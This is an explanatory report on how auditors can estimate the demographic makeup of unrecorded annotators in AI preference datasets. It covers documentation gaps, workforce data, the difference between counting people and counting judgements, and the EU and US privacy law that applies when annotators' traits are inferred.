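# Estimating who the annotators were when a preference dataset does not say

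## What preference data are and what is missing about the people behind them

A preference dataset is a collection of judgements about which of two or more AI answers is better. Developers use these datasets to train and evaluate language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Annotators are the people who provide the judgements or written examples in a dataset. They may be crowdworkers on an online platform, contractors, volunteers or the researchers themselves. Training moves a model towards the answers that annotators preferred, so the preferences of a few dozen or a few thousand people can affect the answers that many more people receive.

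Most preference datasets come with little information about their annotators. An outsider who wants to know how many were women, or how many lived in India, often has to estimate it from something else, such as the workforce the annotators came from, the answers they chose or the way they wrote. A proxy method is any procedure that estimates an unrecorded trait from something correlated with it. The quantity to estimate is the dataset's composition, meaning the share of its annotators or of its judgements that comes from each demographic group.

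### From a prompt to a trained model

Collecting preference data starts with a prompt, which is a question or request to a language model. One or more models then produce candidate answers, typically no more than four. An annotator reads the answers and picks the best one, ranks them or scores them. The record holds the prompt, the preferred answer, at least one rejected answer and sometimes an identifier for the annotator. Without that identifier, users of the dataset cannot tell how many people made the judgements.

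*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a choice that could depend on who is choosing. A user writes about struggling with a loss. One candidate answer offers comfort through the user's faith, and another offers secular comfort. Annotators will differ on which they prefer.

Developers can use such records in two main ways. One is to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers as the annotators would. Write r(x, a) for the score of answer a to prompt x. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b is

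P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, a) − r(x, b)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices annotators made. The developer then has the language model write many answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The other way is direct training, which skips the reward model and trains the language model itself to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Direct preference optimisation is the best-known method of this type.

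The formula has no term for the person who chose. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators prefer the secular answer in the example above. The best fit puts that answer's score about 0.85 points above the religious answer's. The fit is the same whether the 30 dissenters are all over 65 or a cross-section of the whole group, and in both cases the trained model favors secular answers for everybody.

### Who writes which part

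Learning about annotators from their language requires knowing which words they wrote, and they usually did not write most of the words in a preference dataset. Models write the candidate answers in nearly all recent datasets. The prompts may come from the annotators, the researchers or another source.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset unusually rich in text written by annotators. Participants wrote every prompt themselves, in 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, and after each conversation they wrote feedback averaging about 29 words. Before they started, they described their own values and how an AI should behave. Even so, prompts averaged 13 words and model answers 89. Kirk and colleagues asked participants not to let an AI write for them, then read 100 of the human texts and found none that looked machine-written.

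Zhang and colleagues supplied some of the opening prompts in their dataset, Community Alignment. The annotators wrote the rest, along with every message after the first. They also explained their choices in writing for 44% of the comparisons.

Other datasets differ more in who wrote or judged the answers. In OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, people both wrote and judged the answers. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset draws on Reddit, so the people behind it are forum users rather than hired annotators. In UltraFeedback, the judge was GPT-4, an AI model, so there are no human judges to describe.

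In the most minimal preference datasets, researchers supply the prompts, models supply the answers, and annotators only click to record their choices. These datasets contain no text written by annotators, so running software that guesses an author's age or sex from writing on the candidate answers would profile the model. Any estimate of who the annotators were would have to rely on their clicks or on outside information about the workforce.

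### How much documentation is missing

The broadest evidence comes from *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, June 2026), which covers 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers published at the main natural language processing (NLP) conferences between 2018 and 2025. The researchers used a language model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, to fill in a form with 26 categories for each paper. To check its output, they labelled 72 other tasks by hand and settled their disagreements. The model's agreement with those labels was 0.606 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with 0.585 between two people working independently.

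The table gives the share of tasks for which the paper reported each trait. The last column pools the counts from the two periods.

| Trait of the annotators | 2018–2021 (766 tasks) | 2022–2025 (1,901 tasks) | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| Nationality (country of birth) | 0.5% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% | 13.9% |
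| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% | 39.9% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Reporting was almost nonexistent and has clearly improved, but it is still limited. The figure for education is far higher than the rest, largely because Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted education as reported whenever a paper described its annotators as experts. Of the 1,064 tasks they counted as reporting education, 855 had such experts. The remaining tasks, roughly 209 or about 8% of the total, must have reported education in some other way. The true rate is somewhere between 8% and 40%. The rule for residence was also generous, since it was enough for a paper to mention that the annotators worked at an American university.

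Papers reported logistics much more often, giving the source of the annotators for 90.4% of tasks and the number of annotated items for 86.0%. So a reader will often know that the annotators were, say, crowdworkers or students, but nothing else about them. Proxy methods look attractive largely because the recruitment channel is a clue to who the annotators were, and frequently the only one.

These rates may overstate how well the field documents its annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found their papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation", and papers that emphasize annotation may document it better. The rates also cover annotation in general, and only 353 of the tasks, about 13%, asked for comparisons or preferences. But a trait missing from a paper may still have been recorded, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues do not treat its absence as proof that nobody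 asked about it.

Annotator demographics are often missing even for hate speech, where annotators' backgrounds clearly bear on the labels because people disagree about what counts as hateful. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate-speech datasets in 36 languages and found that 78 of them (58%) came with no annotator demographics. Age and gender were each available for 33 datasets (24%), education for 18, nationality or another indication of place for 18, and political leaning for three. This is better reporting than the general audit found, although the audit counted single tasks and this survey counted whole datasets. Both studies cover published work, so they cannot show what companies know about the annotators behind their private data.

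### Datasets with partial and fuller records

A few early preference studies published some information about their annotators, and Kirk and colleagues compared five of them. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues collected judgements on summaries in 2020. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues trained models to follow instructions, and Yuntao Bai and colleagues built Anthropic HH, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. That same year, Deep Ganguli and colleagues had people try to provoke harmful answers, and Amelia Glaese and colleagues collected judgements to improve a dialogue system.

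| Study or dataset | People with demographic data | Traits | Where they lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 21 | Gender, age, ethnicity, education | US 60%, UK 7%, Philippines 7%, elsewhere 27% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 19 of 40 | Gender, age, ethnicity, education | Philippines 22%, Bangladesh 22%, US 17%, elsewhere 39% |
| Bai and colleagues (Anthropic HH) | 28, who gave over 80% of the feedback | The same four and sexual orientation | US 100% |
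| Ganguli and colleagues | 115 of 324 | The same four and sexual orientation | US 100% |
| Glaese and colleagues | 533 | The same four and sexual orientation | UK 100% |
| PRISM | 1,500 of 1,500 | Gender, age, ethnicity, education, religion, employment, marital status, English proficiency, country of birth | US 26%, UK 23%, elsewhere 51% |
| Community Alignment | At least the 2,215 in its balanced subset, of 3,603 | Gender, age, ethnicity | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |

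When only some annotators report their demographics, the makeup of the whole group can remain uncertain over a wide range. Ouyang and colleagues had 40 annotators, of whom 19 answered the demographic questions and eight of those were women. The share of women in the whole group could therefore be anywhere from 20%, if none of the other 21 were women, to 72.5%, if all of them were. Demographic percentages have also been published for Anthropic HH, but as Zhang and colleagues note, its public version does not separate the judgements by annotator, so nobody outside can connect those percentages to particular choices.

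Kirk and colleagues' comparison has no recruitment entries for the five early studies. They criticise existing datasets in general for using small or biased samples from narrow crowdwork or tech communities. For PRISM, they recruited fluent English speakers through Prolific, a platform where people take part in studies for pay, and paid them £9 an hour. They ran 33 separate country studies so that the most active workforces would not dominate the sample, and in the US and the UK they matched the sample to census figures on age, gender and ethnicity. The platform still limited whom they could recruit, and all 6,584 African workers who passed the screening lived in South Africa.

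Zhang and colleagues hired the annotators for Community Alignment through a data-labelling platform, at $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. Annotators went through training and attention tests. The dataset has 233,319 comparisons, and the median annotator made 67 of them, compared with 19 in PRISM. Having more choices from each person is valuable to an auditor because it gives more information about that person.

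The traits in PRISM are self-reported. Self-report is the usual and best available reference for testing a proxy method, but it has errors. Kirk and colleagues had Prolific admit only people born in the country where they lived, but 179 participants (12%) gave different countries of birth and residence in the survey. For ethnicity, participants answered in their own words and produced 264 distinct answers. GPT-4 Turbo first sorted these into groups and classed people who had written "American" as White. Two of the researchers then checked the sorting and agreed with each other on 94% of cases. A proxy's estimate may therefore sometimes differ from the final category because of how the answer was sorted.

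### Representativeness, and how much composition matters

The target population is the group the annotators are supposed to represent, such as a country's adults or a model's users. Representativeness is the degree to which the dataset's composition matches that population on stated traits. Kirk and colleagues call their US and UK samples representative after matching on age, gender and ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues matched part of Community Alignment on the same three traits but call it only "balanced". They keep "representative" for a separate survey of 15,000 people by the polling firm YouGov, which also matched on education and region. Their usage is safer because a sample can match the census on three traits and still consist entirely of people who do paid tasks online.

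Kirk and colleagues tested how the makeup of the group choosing a model affects how well that model serves other people. They drew groups at random from the US and UK samples, let each group pick its favourite among the 21 models, and then looked at how other participants had rated that model. Groups made up only of American men tended to pick models that served the US sample less well than mixed groups' picks did. Groups of 100 White Americans appeared to choose slightly better than mixed groups for the whole population on average, but their choices left non-White participants worse off. The study simulated a choice among finished models, so it is indirect evidence about training.

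Model rankings also varied by region. One model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and another rose seven in Africa. Some of this may be noise, because PRISM had only 60 participants from Asia, and the order of the top ten models was unstable even in random samples of 100 people.

Composition may matter less than these results suggest, because people within a group disagree a great deal. In the US sample, participants who saw the most popular model's answer next to three others preferred it only 45% of the time. In the YouGov survey, Zhang and colleagues asked people in five countries to choose between answers that reflected traditional or secular values, and between answers that stressed security or self-expression. Choices differed little between countries but widely within each one, so knowing that a dataset's annotators were Italian rather than Brazilian would have helped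 little in predicting their choices on those prompts. This finding does not show how well other traits predict choices.

The second reason is that annotators can choose only among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer the same everyday prompts in the ordinary way, and on average only 15% of sets of four answers included one with traditional values. If every answer is secular, a religious annotator cannot express a religious preference, and hiring more religious annotators does not change that.

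In their training experiment, they had an AI judge choose between the original answers in PRISM, always picking the one that better fitted a chosen value, such as traditional values. This amounts to a pool of annotators who all agree, which is more skewed than any real workforce. Yet in head-to-head comparisons on the chosen value, the models they fine-tuned on these choices beat the original model only about as often as chance would predict. When the answers to the same prompt were deliberately varied, the win rate rose to around 70–90%. The experiment covers only two broad dimensions of values, and the judge made errors, so it does not rule out effects on tone, length or what a model refuses to discuss. But it suggests that an older dataset could have a badly skewed annotator pool whose values had little effect on the trained model. The same lack of contrast between answers would also make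 those annotators harder to identify from their choices.

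## Deciding what to estimate and collecting the surviving records

An auditor should decide exactly what to estimate before looking for evidence. "The share of women" can mean several numbers for the same dataset, and an auditor who chooses among them afterwards may end up with whichever one the evidence best supports. The next step is to gather surviving records about the workforce, since using them doesn't require guessing about individual annotators.

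### Choosing the trait and the target population

The choice of categories can change the estimate a great deal. Zhang and colleagues asked the Community Alignment annotators about their politics. In France, 25.5% placed themselves on the left, 16.0% on the right and 16.4% in the centre. The other 42% preferred not to say or did not think of themselves in those terms. If they are excluded, the left's share rises from 25.5% to 44%. An auditor can defend either figure if they commit to it in advance.

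Some demographic categories differ between countries. For ethnicity, Zhang and colleagues used groups such as White and Asian in the US, immigrant and non-immigrant in France, and Indo-Aryan and Dravidian in India. These groups cannot be combined into one ethnic breakdown of the dataset. Recorded gender also depends on who collected it. Prolific's own records offer only "Male" and "Female", according to *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people evaluate inputs altered to fool an AI model. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), an experiment on Prolific, also gave participants a non-binary option and used their answers instead of the platform's records.

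The target population is harder to settle. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) treat it as an open question for labelling work in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course on applying survey methods to AI training data. They distinguish two ways of missing the target population: coverage error, which arises when some kinds of people cannot be recruited at all, and sampling error, which arises from which of the available people get the work.

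A claim that a dataset is representative means little unless it names the population. Zhang and colleagues chose the users of generative AI in each country as their target. They had no figures on the ethnicity of users, so for that they used the census or the nearest substitute. Two-thirds of the annotators in their balanced Indian subset were aged 18 to 34, which is within five percentage points of the target share. Compared with all Indian adults, the same group would probably look far too young.

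The auditor also has to say which part of the data the estimate covers. OpenAssistant's creators released several versions of their dataset, including one with every conversation and one with only the completed ones, and different people may have contributed to each. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 annotators who failed quality or performance checks, so the people they recruited differ from the people whose judgements remain. Composition can also vary by topic. Eckman and colleagues note that large annotation projects typically have about three people label each item, far too few to represent a population. An auditor interested in answers about religion should estimate who judged those answers, because the annotators could be balanced across the whole dataset but not on that topic.

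### Counting people or judgements

Suppose there are N annotators. Write g_i = 1 if annotator i is a woman and 0 otherwise, and n_i for the number of judgements that annotator made. The two possible shares are

Share of annotators = (g_1 + … + g_N) / N

Share of judgements = (n_1 g_1 + … + n_N g_N) / (n_1 + … + n_N)

Suppose a dataset has 9,000 judgements from 100 annotators, half of them women. Ten of the men make 450 judgements each, for a total of 4,500, and the other 90 people make 50 each. The 50 women therefore make 2,500 judgements, so the dataset is 50% female by annotator but 27.8% female by judgement.

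The gap between the two shares equals the covariance of workload and gender divided by the average workload. In the example, this is −20/90, or about −22 percentage points. An uneven workload changes the share only when workload is correlated with the trait, but this correlation can easily arise by chance when a few people do most of the work. A standard formula from survey statistics, (sum of n_i)² / (sum of n_i²), gives the number of equally busy annotators that would produce the same amount of chance variation. Here it gives 36, although 100 people took part.

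The workloads in the example are realistic. The ten busy men do nine times as much as everyone else, and the busiest annotator in Community Alignment completed 249 conversations, 9.6 times the median of 26. Work in Community Alignment is probably spread more evenly overall than in the example, though, because the average of about 65 comparisons per annotator is close to the median. Other datasets are more concentrated. In Anthropic HH, 28 people gave over 80% of the feedback, and *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) attributes a significant share of its dataset to a small number of power users.

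Work is also unevenly divided among workers across a whole platform. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) collected the work histories of 408 Prolific workers, with 712,930 submissions in all. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone does the same amount and close to 1 when one person does everything. The workers' submissions had a Gini of 0.575, compared with 0.4 in the example above. Some of this inequality may arise because the histories cover different lengths of time. The submissions also went to many studies rather than one dataset.

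Whether to count judgements or annotators depends on the question. If training gives every judgement equal weight, the share of judgements describes whose preferences the model learned from, while the share of annotators describes who got to take part. Pool statistics count workers, so they bear most directly on the share of annotators, and an auditor needs information on workloads to estimate the share of judgements from them. Training can also weight judgements unequally. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues turned each choice among four answers into three training pairs. A developer who did this in a dataset that also contained two-way choices would give each four-way choice three times the weight of a two-way choice.

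### What the records can establish

The best place to start is the dataset's paper, its appendices and its card (the short description published with the data), which may include a table of demographics. The summary wording can mislead. *Human Trust in AI Search* describes 4,927 American participants as a representative sample matched on age, gender and ethnicity, but the same passage says the sample had too few people over 65 and too many aged 25 to 44, because Prolific had trouble filling the rarer groups at that size. Kirk and colleagues also found some skew in their census-matched samples after collection, and could correct it only partly.

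A recruitment plan is weaker evidence of who the annotators were than a record of who completed the work. Zhang and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of men and women, and in most cases their vendor invited people who matched the targets, but it was difficult to get them to finish. In India, 69% of the final annotators were men, so an auditor who had only the plan would have underestimated the share of men by 19 percentage points. Annotators over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call, so their work was often late or unfinished.

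Filters on who may take part are useful mainly for ruling people out, and they depend on accurate participant profiles. Kirk and colleagues ended up with some participants from countries they had not targeted, and cite outdated or incorrect Prolific details as a reason. *SCOOTER* lists what researchers could export from those profiles in June 2025, including age, sex, ethnicity, nationality, languages, and student and employment status, but not education or politics. Prolific flags entries that have expired.

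Language is a poor guide to location. Zhang and colleagues wrote all their instructions in English, and their vendor screened for some English proficiency, yet 66% of the comparisons are in other languages. An auditor who saw only the instructions might have placed the annotators in English-speaking countries. If the auditor saw only the Portuguese conversations, they might have taken the annotators for ordinary Brazilians, even though the screening excluded people who spoke no English. The amount of text in each language can also mislead. OpenAssistant has a lot of Spanish because prominent people in the Spanish machine learning community publicised the project.

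A vendor's name gives only limited evidence of who the annotators were. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, looked at 30 data-work vendors and found that 20 had their headquarters in the US, but it warns that the work may happen elsewhere. Vendors also share workers and hire through one another. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports that GlobalLogic, which supplies workers for Google projects, uses at least seven subcontractors. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's task platform UHRS takes workers through Clickworker, Appen and OneForma. A list of the countries where a vendor recruits shows where its annotators could have come from, but not how many came from each.

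Job advertisements can be more specific. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), a page on a job board that collects listings from the platforms, showed 4,968 open roles, 18% of them open worldwide. An archived advertisement for the right project could therefore rule out many countries, though it would not show which of the people eligible to apply did the work.

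It is hard to infer where annotators were from their pay without the vendor's rate table. Community Alignment's vendor set rates by country and education, so someone with its table could work out which combinations of the two earned a given amount. Without such a table, rates vary too much between vendors to indicate location. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compared roles open to US residents on 4 December 2026 and found that the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In law, medicine and finance, rates ranged from $24 to $300 an hour. Low pay does not show that a company sent the work abroad, either. The American workers whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed in 2025 reported a median of $15 an hour, about half the lowest rate for Community Alignment, which had annotators in India and Brazil.

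Timestamps contain information about location. Sehgal and colleagues opened a survey of 2,500 Prolific workers during the British morning, without country quotas, and 71% of those who answered lived in the UK, although Prolific had almost twice as many active American workers as British ones at the time. The researchers attribute the imbalance partly to the hour. But inferring a country from timestamps requires assumptions about when people work. Raymond and colleagues found that Egyptian data workers were busiest between 5 and 9 in the morning. An auditor who assumed that work starts at nine would place them four time zones too far east. These workers also did less on Sundays, although Egypt's weekend is Friday and Saturday. The researchers attribute this to clients in countries that take Sunday off.

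Annotator IDs are the most valuable of these records for deciding whether to count people or judgements, because they let an auditor measure workloads directly. An ID usually stands for an account, and one person may have several. Occasionally, an answer comes only partly from the account holder. Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT had contributed to about 1% of submissions in their sample.

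Prolific workers can download a history of their submissions that lists each study's title and publisher and when they started and finished. Of the 767 people Sehgal and colleagues invited, 425 shared theirs. An auditor who could reach the workers, and had a legal basis for asking, might use these files to confirm who took part in a dataset's studies. The files have no unique study number, so the auditor would have to match studies by title and publisher. Workers who share their files might also differ from those who don't.

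### Who does this work

Eckman and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that crowdworkers tend to be younger and better educated than the general public and to have lower incomes. The table gives more recent figures for particular pools.

| Pool and source | Date | How people entered the sample | Main figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific workers in the US, UK and Canada (Sehgal and colleagues) | July 2026 | Platform counts of active workers; open survey of 2,500 without quotas | 101,954 active in the US, 53,504 in the UK, 12,785 in Canada; 17% of survey respondents aged 55 or over |
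| Egyptian workers on Microworkers and Clickworker (Raymond and colleagues) | May–September 2024 | Paid survey task on both platforms; 639 complete responses | 76% men; 74% aged 18–34; 70% with at least a bachelor's degree |
| US data workers at 28 vendors (AWU-CWA and TechEquity) | April–July 2025 | Social media and worker networks; 160 responses | 52% women, 39% men; 80% White; 34% disabled |
| Community Alignment's annotators in five countries (Zhang and colleagues) | April–May and September–October 2025 | One vendor recruiting towards demographic targets; 3,603 people | Men from 50% (France) to 69% (India); aged 18–34 from 42% (US) to 74% (India); post-secondary graduates 74–82% |

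The Prolific worker counts are the most reliable numbers here because they come from the platform, but they cover only three countries. The survey's age figure is less reliable because most respondents were British. Sehgal and colleagues report that, within each country, their sample differed only modestly from the active pool on most demographics, but it under-represented people with fewer than 100 approved submissions.

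The two sources on American AI workers differ on gender and race. Men made up 39% of the union survey and 55% of Community Alignment's US annotators. White people were 80% of those who gave their race in the union survey, compared with about 62% in Community Alignment. Neither group is a random sample. The union piloted its questionnaire among members and spread it through worker networks, which probably favored people with union contacts, while Zhang and colleagues steered recruitment towards targets. The union survey had 160 responses, so even a random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of about eight percentage points. An auditor of an American dataset should use both sets of figures as a range.

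The Egyptian and Indian figures are closer to each other, since both groups are mostly young and mostly male. That fits the older worldwide survey by the International Labour Organization that Raymond and colleagues cite, in which only one in five workers in developing countries was a woman. This is still too little evidence to support firm conclusions about other countries.

### How fast the pools change

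Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform that launched in 2005 and supplied labels for much machine learning research, permanently closed on 30 September 2026. It had been losing workers for years. Krista Pawloski, a data worker and organiser, said many had moved to competing platforms, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. Demographic figures from the platform's early years may therefore be a poor guide even to who worked there in its last years.

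Turnover is fast elsewhere too. Respondents to the US survey had spent a median of one year with their current employer, and only 21% had stayed more than three years. Most of the Egyptian respondents had used their platforms for less than seven months. At that rate, a survey taken two years before a dataset was collected describes mostly different people from those in the pool at collection.

The kind of person vendors look for is also changing. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that start-ups are paying white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. The median rate advertised on AITraining.jobs in December 2026 was $50 an hour, more than three times the median in the 2025 union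 survey, although advertised rates are not earnings.

Comparisons over time need care, because the samples often differ in more than their dates. Raymond and colleagues found that 36% of Egyptian workers were married, and compared this with the International Labour Organization's 2018 figure of 55% married or living with a partner. They call the change stark and suggest that the respondents' youth and unstable jobs explain it. But the earlier figure covers developing countries in general and includes unmarried couples, so differences in geography and definition may explain the gap as much as change over time does.

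The mix of annotators can change within a single dataset. Zhang and colleagues collected Community Alignment in two waves about five months apart and aimed the second at groups that the first had missed. Where timestamps survive, an auditor should estimate each wave separately, using demographic figures for the annotator pool from the same months. For old Mechanical Turk datasets, those figures have to come from surveys run at the time, since nobody can now recruit a new sample through the platform.

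## Privacy, consent and law when traits are inferred

Using a classifier to guess an annotator's religion from their messages could expose that person, and in the EU it may be illegal. Before starting, an auditor needs to check whether anyone could identify the annotators, whether the law gives the trait special protection, and what legal basis would cover the work. They should also check whether a less intrusive source, such as the dataset's documentation, could answer the question.

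### Labelling, storing and publishing

A proxy audit can involve three acts, each with its own risks. The last column of the table refers to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

| Act | Example | What can go wrong | Position under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling a person | A classifier marks annotator 217 as probably Muslim | The guess may be wrong, or it may be right and something the annotator wanted to keep private | Covered if someone could identify the annotator, even if the label exists only briefly |
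| Storing the label | The auditor keeps a file of annotator IDs and guesses | Someone may leak the file, demand it in court or reuse it, and the vendor can match IDs to names | Covered for as long as the file exists |
| Publishing a group share | "About 12% of the annotators were Muslim" | A small group can expose its members, and a figure can stigmatise a workforce | Not covered if nobody can learn about an identifiable person from it |

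Publishing only a group share doesn't change the fact that individual annotators were labelled to produce it. Some methods avoid labelling individuals, such as applying a platform's published gender split to the dataset.

Quantification methods estimate group shares without needing each individual label to be right. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) tested several, and two gave precise estimates of differences between groups while classifying individuals poorly. Leaking these poor individual guesses would do less damage than leaking accurate ones. But the software still needs data about each person as input, so the GDPR can still apply.

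Stored labels also create duties towards the annotators, who can ask to see the personal data an organisation holds on them. Uber drivers have used these requests to defend their rights as workers, according to Turki's November 2026 report in *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

### Inferred traits in EU data protection law

The GDPR covers information about identifiable people and binds organisations established in the EU, wherever their annotators live. A dataset that replaces names with random IDs may still be covered, since the vendor may know who each ID belongs to. Whether an outside auditor holds personal data depends largely on whether they could realistically identify the annotators, which is more likely when the dataset contains long messages about people's lives.

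The EU is negotiating its definition of personal data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing it, but the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing one, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing certain kinds of personal data unless an exception applies. These include data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Age, gender and country of residence are not on the list, so an auditor who estimates them still needs a legal ground, but not one of the narrower exceptions in Article 9.

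In case C-184/20, *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that publishing data that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait counts as processing sensitive data under Article 9. Lithuania required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. The court reasoned that Article 9 would lose its effect if it excluded information that reveals a sensitive trait only through comparison or deduction.

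The formal ruling concerned publication and sexual orientation, but Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* reads its reasoning as covering any personal data that may indirectly reveal a trait listed in Article 9. On that reading, some preference datasets may be sensitive before anyone runs a classifier. For example, an annotator who repeatedly prefers answers offering religious comfort has left evidence of their beliefs. The case for applying Article 9 is stronger when an auditor deliberately labels annotators by religion.

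A high error rate is not a defence either. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the court that decided the Lithuanian case held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. This matters for classifiers, which may be wrong a third of the time, whereas the deduction in the Lithuanian case was fairly safe.

The exceptions in Article 9 include explicit consent and research carried out under EU or national law with suitable safeguards. A university team may be able to use the research exception, depending on the country. Article 9 also allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest if a law provides for it, as the AI Act does for detecting bias.

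### What the AI Act permits

The EU's AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, process sensitive data to find and correct bias. Providers are organisations that develop a system or put it on the market under their own name. A general-purpose chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, so the permission was little help to the developers who rely most on preference data.

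That changed on 27 July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force. It replaced the old rule, Article 10(5), with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to providers of other AI systems and models and to deployers, the organisations that use a system. The legislators reasoned that biases can also arise in those systems and models, and through deployers' actions.

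The full article, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls that the organisation documents.
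- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The processing must also be "strictly necessary". The Commission had proposed only "necessary", but the Council and Parliament both insisted on the stricter standard, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The wider permission creates no duty to look for bias.

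This article is of little use to an independent auditor, who is neither the provider nor the deployer. A developer relying on it also cannot give the sensitive data to an outside auditor, because no other party may have access. It is less clear whether this restriction excludes a contractor working entirely on the developer's instructions.

Even a developer would have trouble showing that it needed to infer its annotators' traits. For systems that are not high-risk, the article covers biases likely to harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or cause unlawful discrimination. An unbalanced annotator pool might cause such a bias, but it is not one itself. The developer might be able to test the model's behaviour directly or survey current annotators anonymously instead. If either would work, it is hard to argue that guessing annotators' religion from their messages is strictly necessary.

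Some organisations think the permission is still too wide. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, says the amendment weakens or complicates safeguards on sensitive data. The European Disability Forum's *Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) also treats the change as a problem. Data protection authorities commented on the Commission's proposal before legislators restored the stricter standard. They warned that making the Act easier to apply must not lower the protection of fundamental rights, according to Mondaq, a legal commentary site.

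### The United States as a contrast

Congress has traditionally written American privacy law sector by sector. Under the Safe Harbor rule in HIPAA, the health privacy law, a hospital can treat records as de-identified after removing 18 kinds of identifier, provided it does not know that the remaining information could identify someone. The rule concerns identification, so it does not stop a recipient from guessing a patient's religion from what remains. HIPAA also does not normally cover annotation vendors, since it applies to health providers, insurers and companies working for them.

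State laws fill some of the gap. California's consumer privacy law counts inferences used to build a profile of someone as personal information, but it applies mainly to larger businesses. A university researcher in California might therefore face few legal limits on labelling American annotators by ethnicity, while a researcher in Paris would need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR to do the same with identifiable annotators. Even where such labelling is legal, annotators may strongly object to it.

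### Consent, anonymity and the problem of invisible exclusion

Annotators who agreed to compare chatbot answers did not agree to let someone guess their ethnicity. Researchers can get real consent for this kind of work. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They explained their aims, obtained explicit consent and paid the participants. An auditor of an old dataset can rarely do the same. Few annotators could have foreseen how much a language model would infer from text with the obvious clues removed, which weakens the argument that those who knew their data would be public accepted later reuse.

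Anonymity matters most to people who would be in danger without it. A gay annotator in a country that criminalises homosexuality may judge answers about relationships honestly because they trust that nobody will trace their choices back to them. If an auditor publishes guesses about annotators' sexuality next to their IDs, the vendor can look up the names. Even a wrong guess could do harm, because an employer or the police might believe it. It is hard to know how many annotators are in this position, because those most at risk have good reason to stay quiet.

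Guesses can also contradict how people describe themselves. Fabris and colleagues prefer self-reported labels for this reason, and note that fixed categories can erase people who do not fit them. In Zaman and Garimella's study, the model labelled half of the women as men. The study recorded only two genders, and a classifier built on the same categories would misclassify every non-binary person. Keeping the guesses secret avoids insulting individuals, but the errors can still distort the published share of each group.

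The argument for making estimates anyway is that people cannot challenge an exclusion they cannot see. Most annotation papers do not report even the annotators' gender. Fabris and colleagues describe a similar problem in companies, which often avoid collecting sensitive data because of legal limits, privacy policies or fear of bad publicity, and then cannot easily check whether their systems treat groups fairly. They cite a survey in which most industry practitioners said tools for auditing fairness without individual demographics would be very useful.

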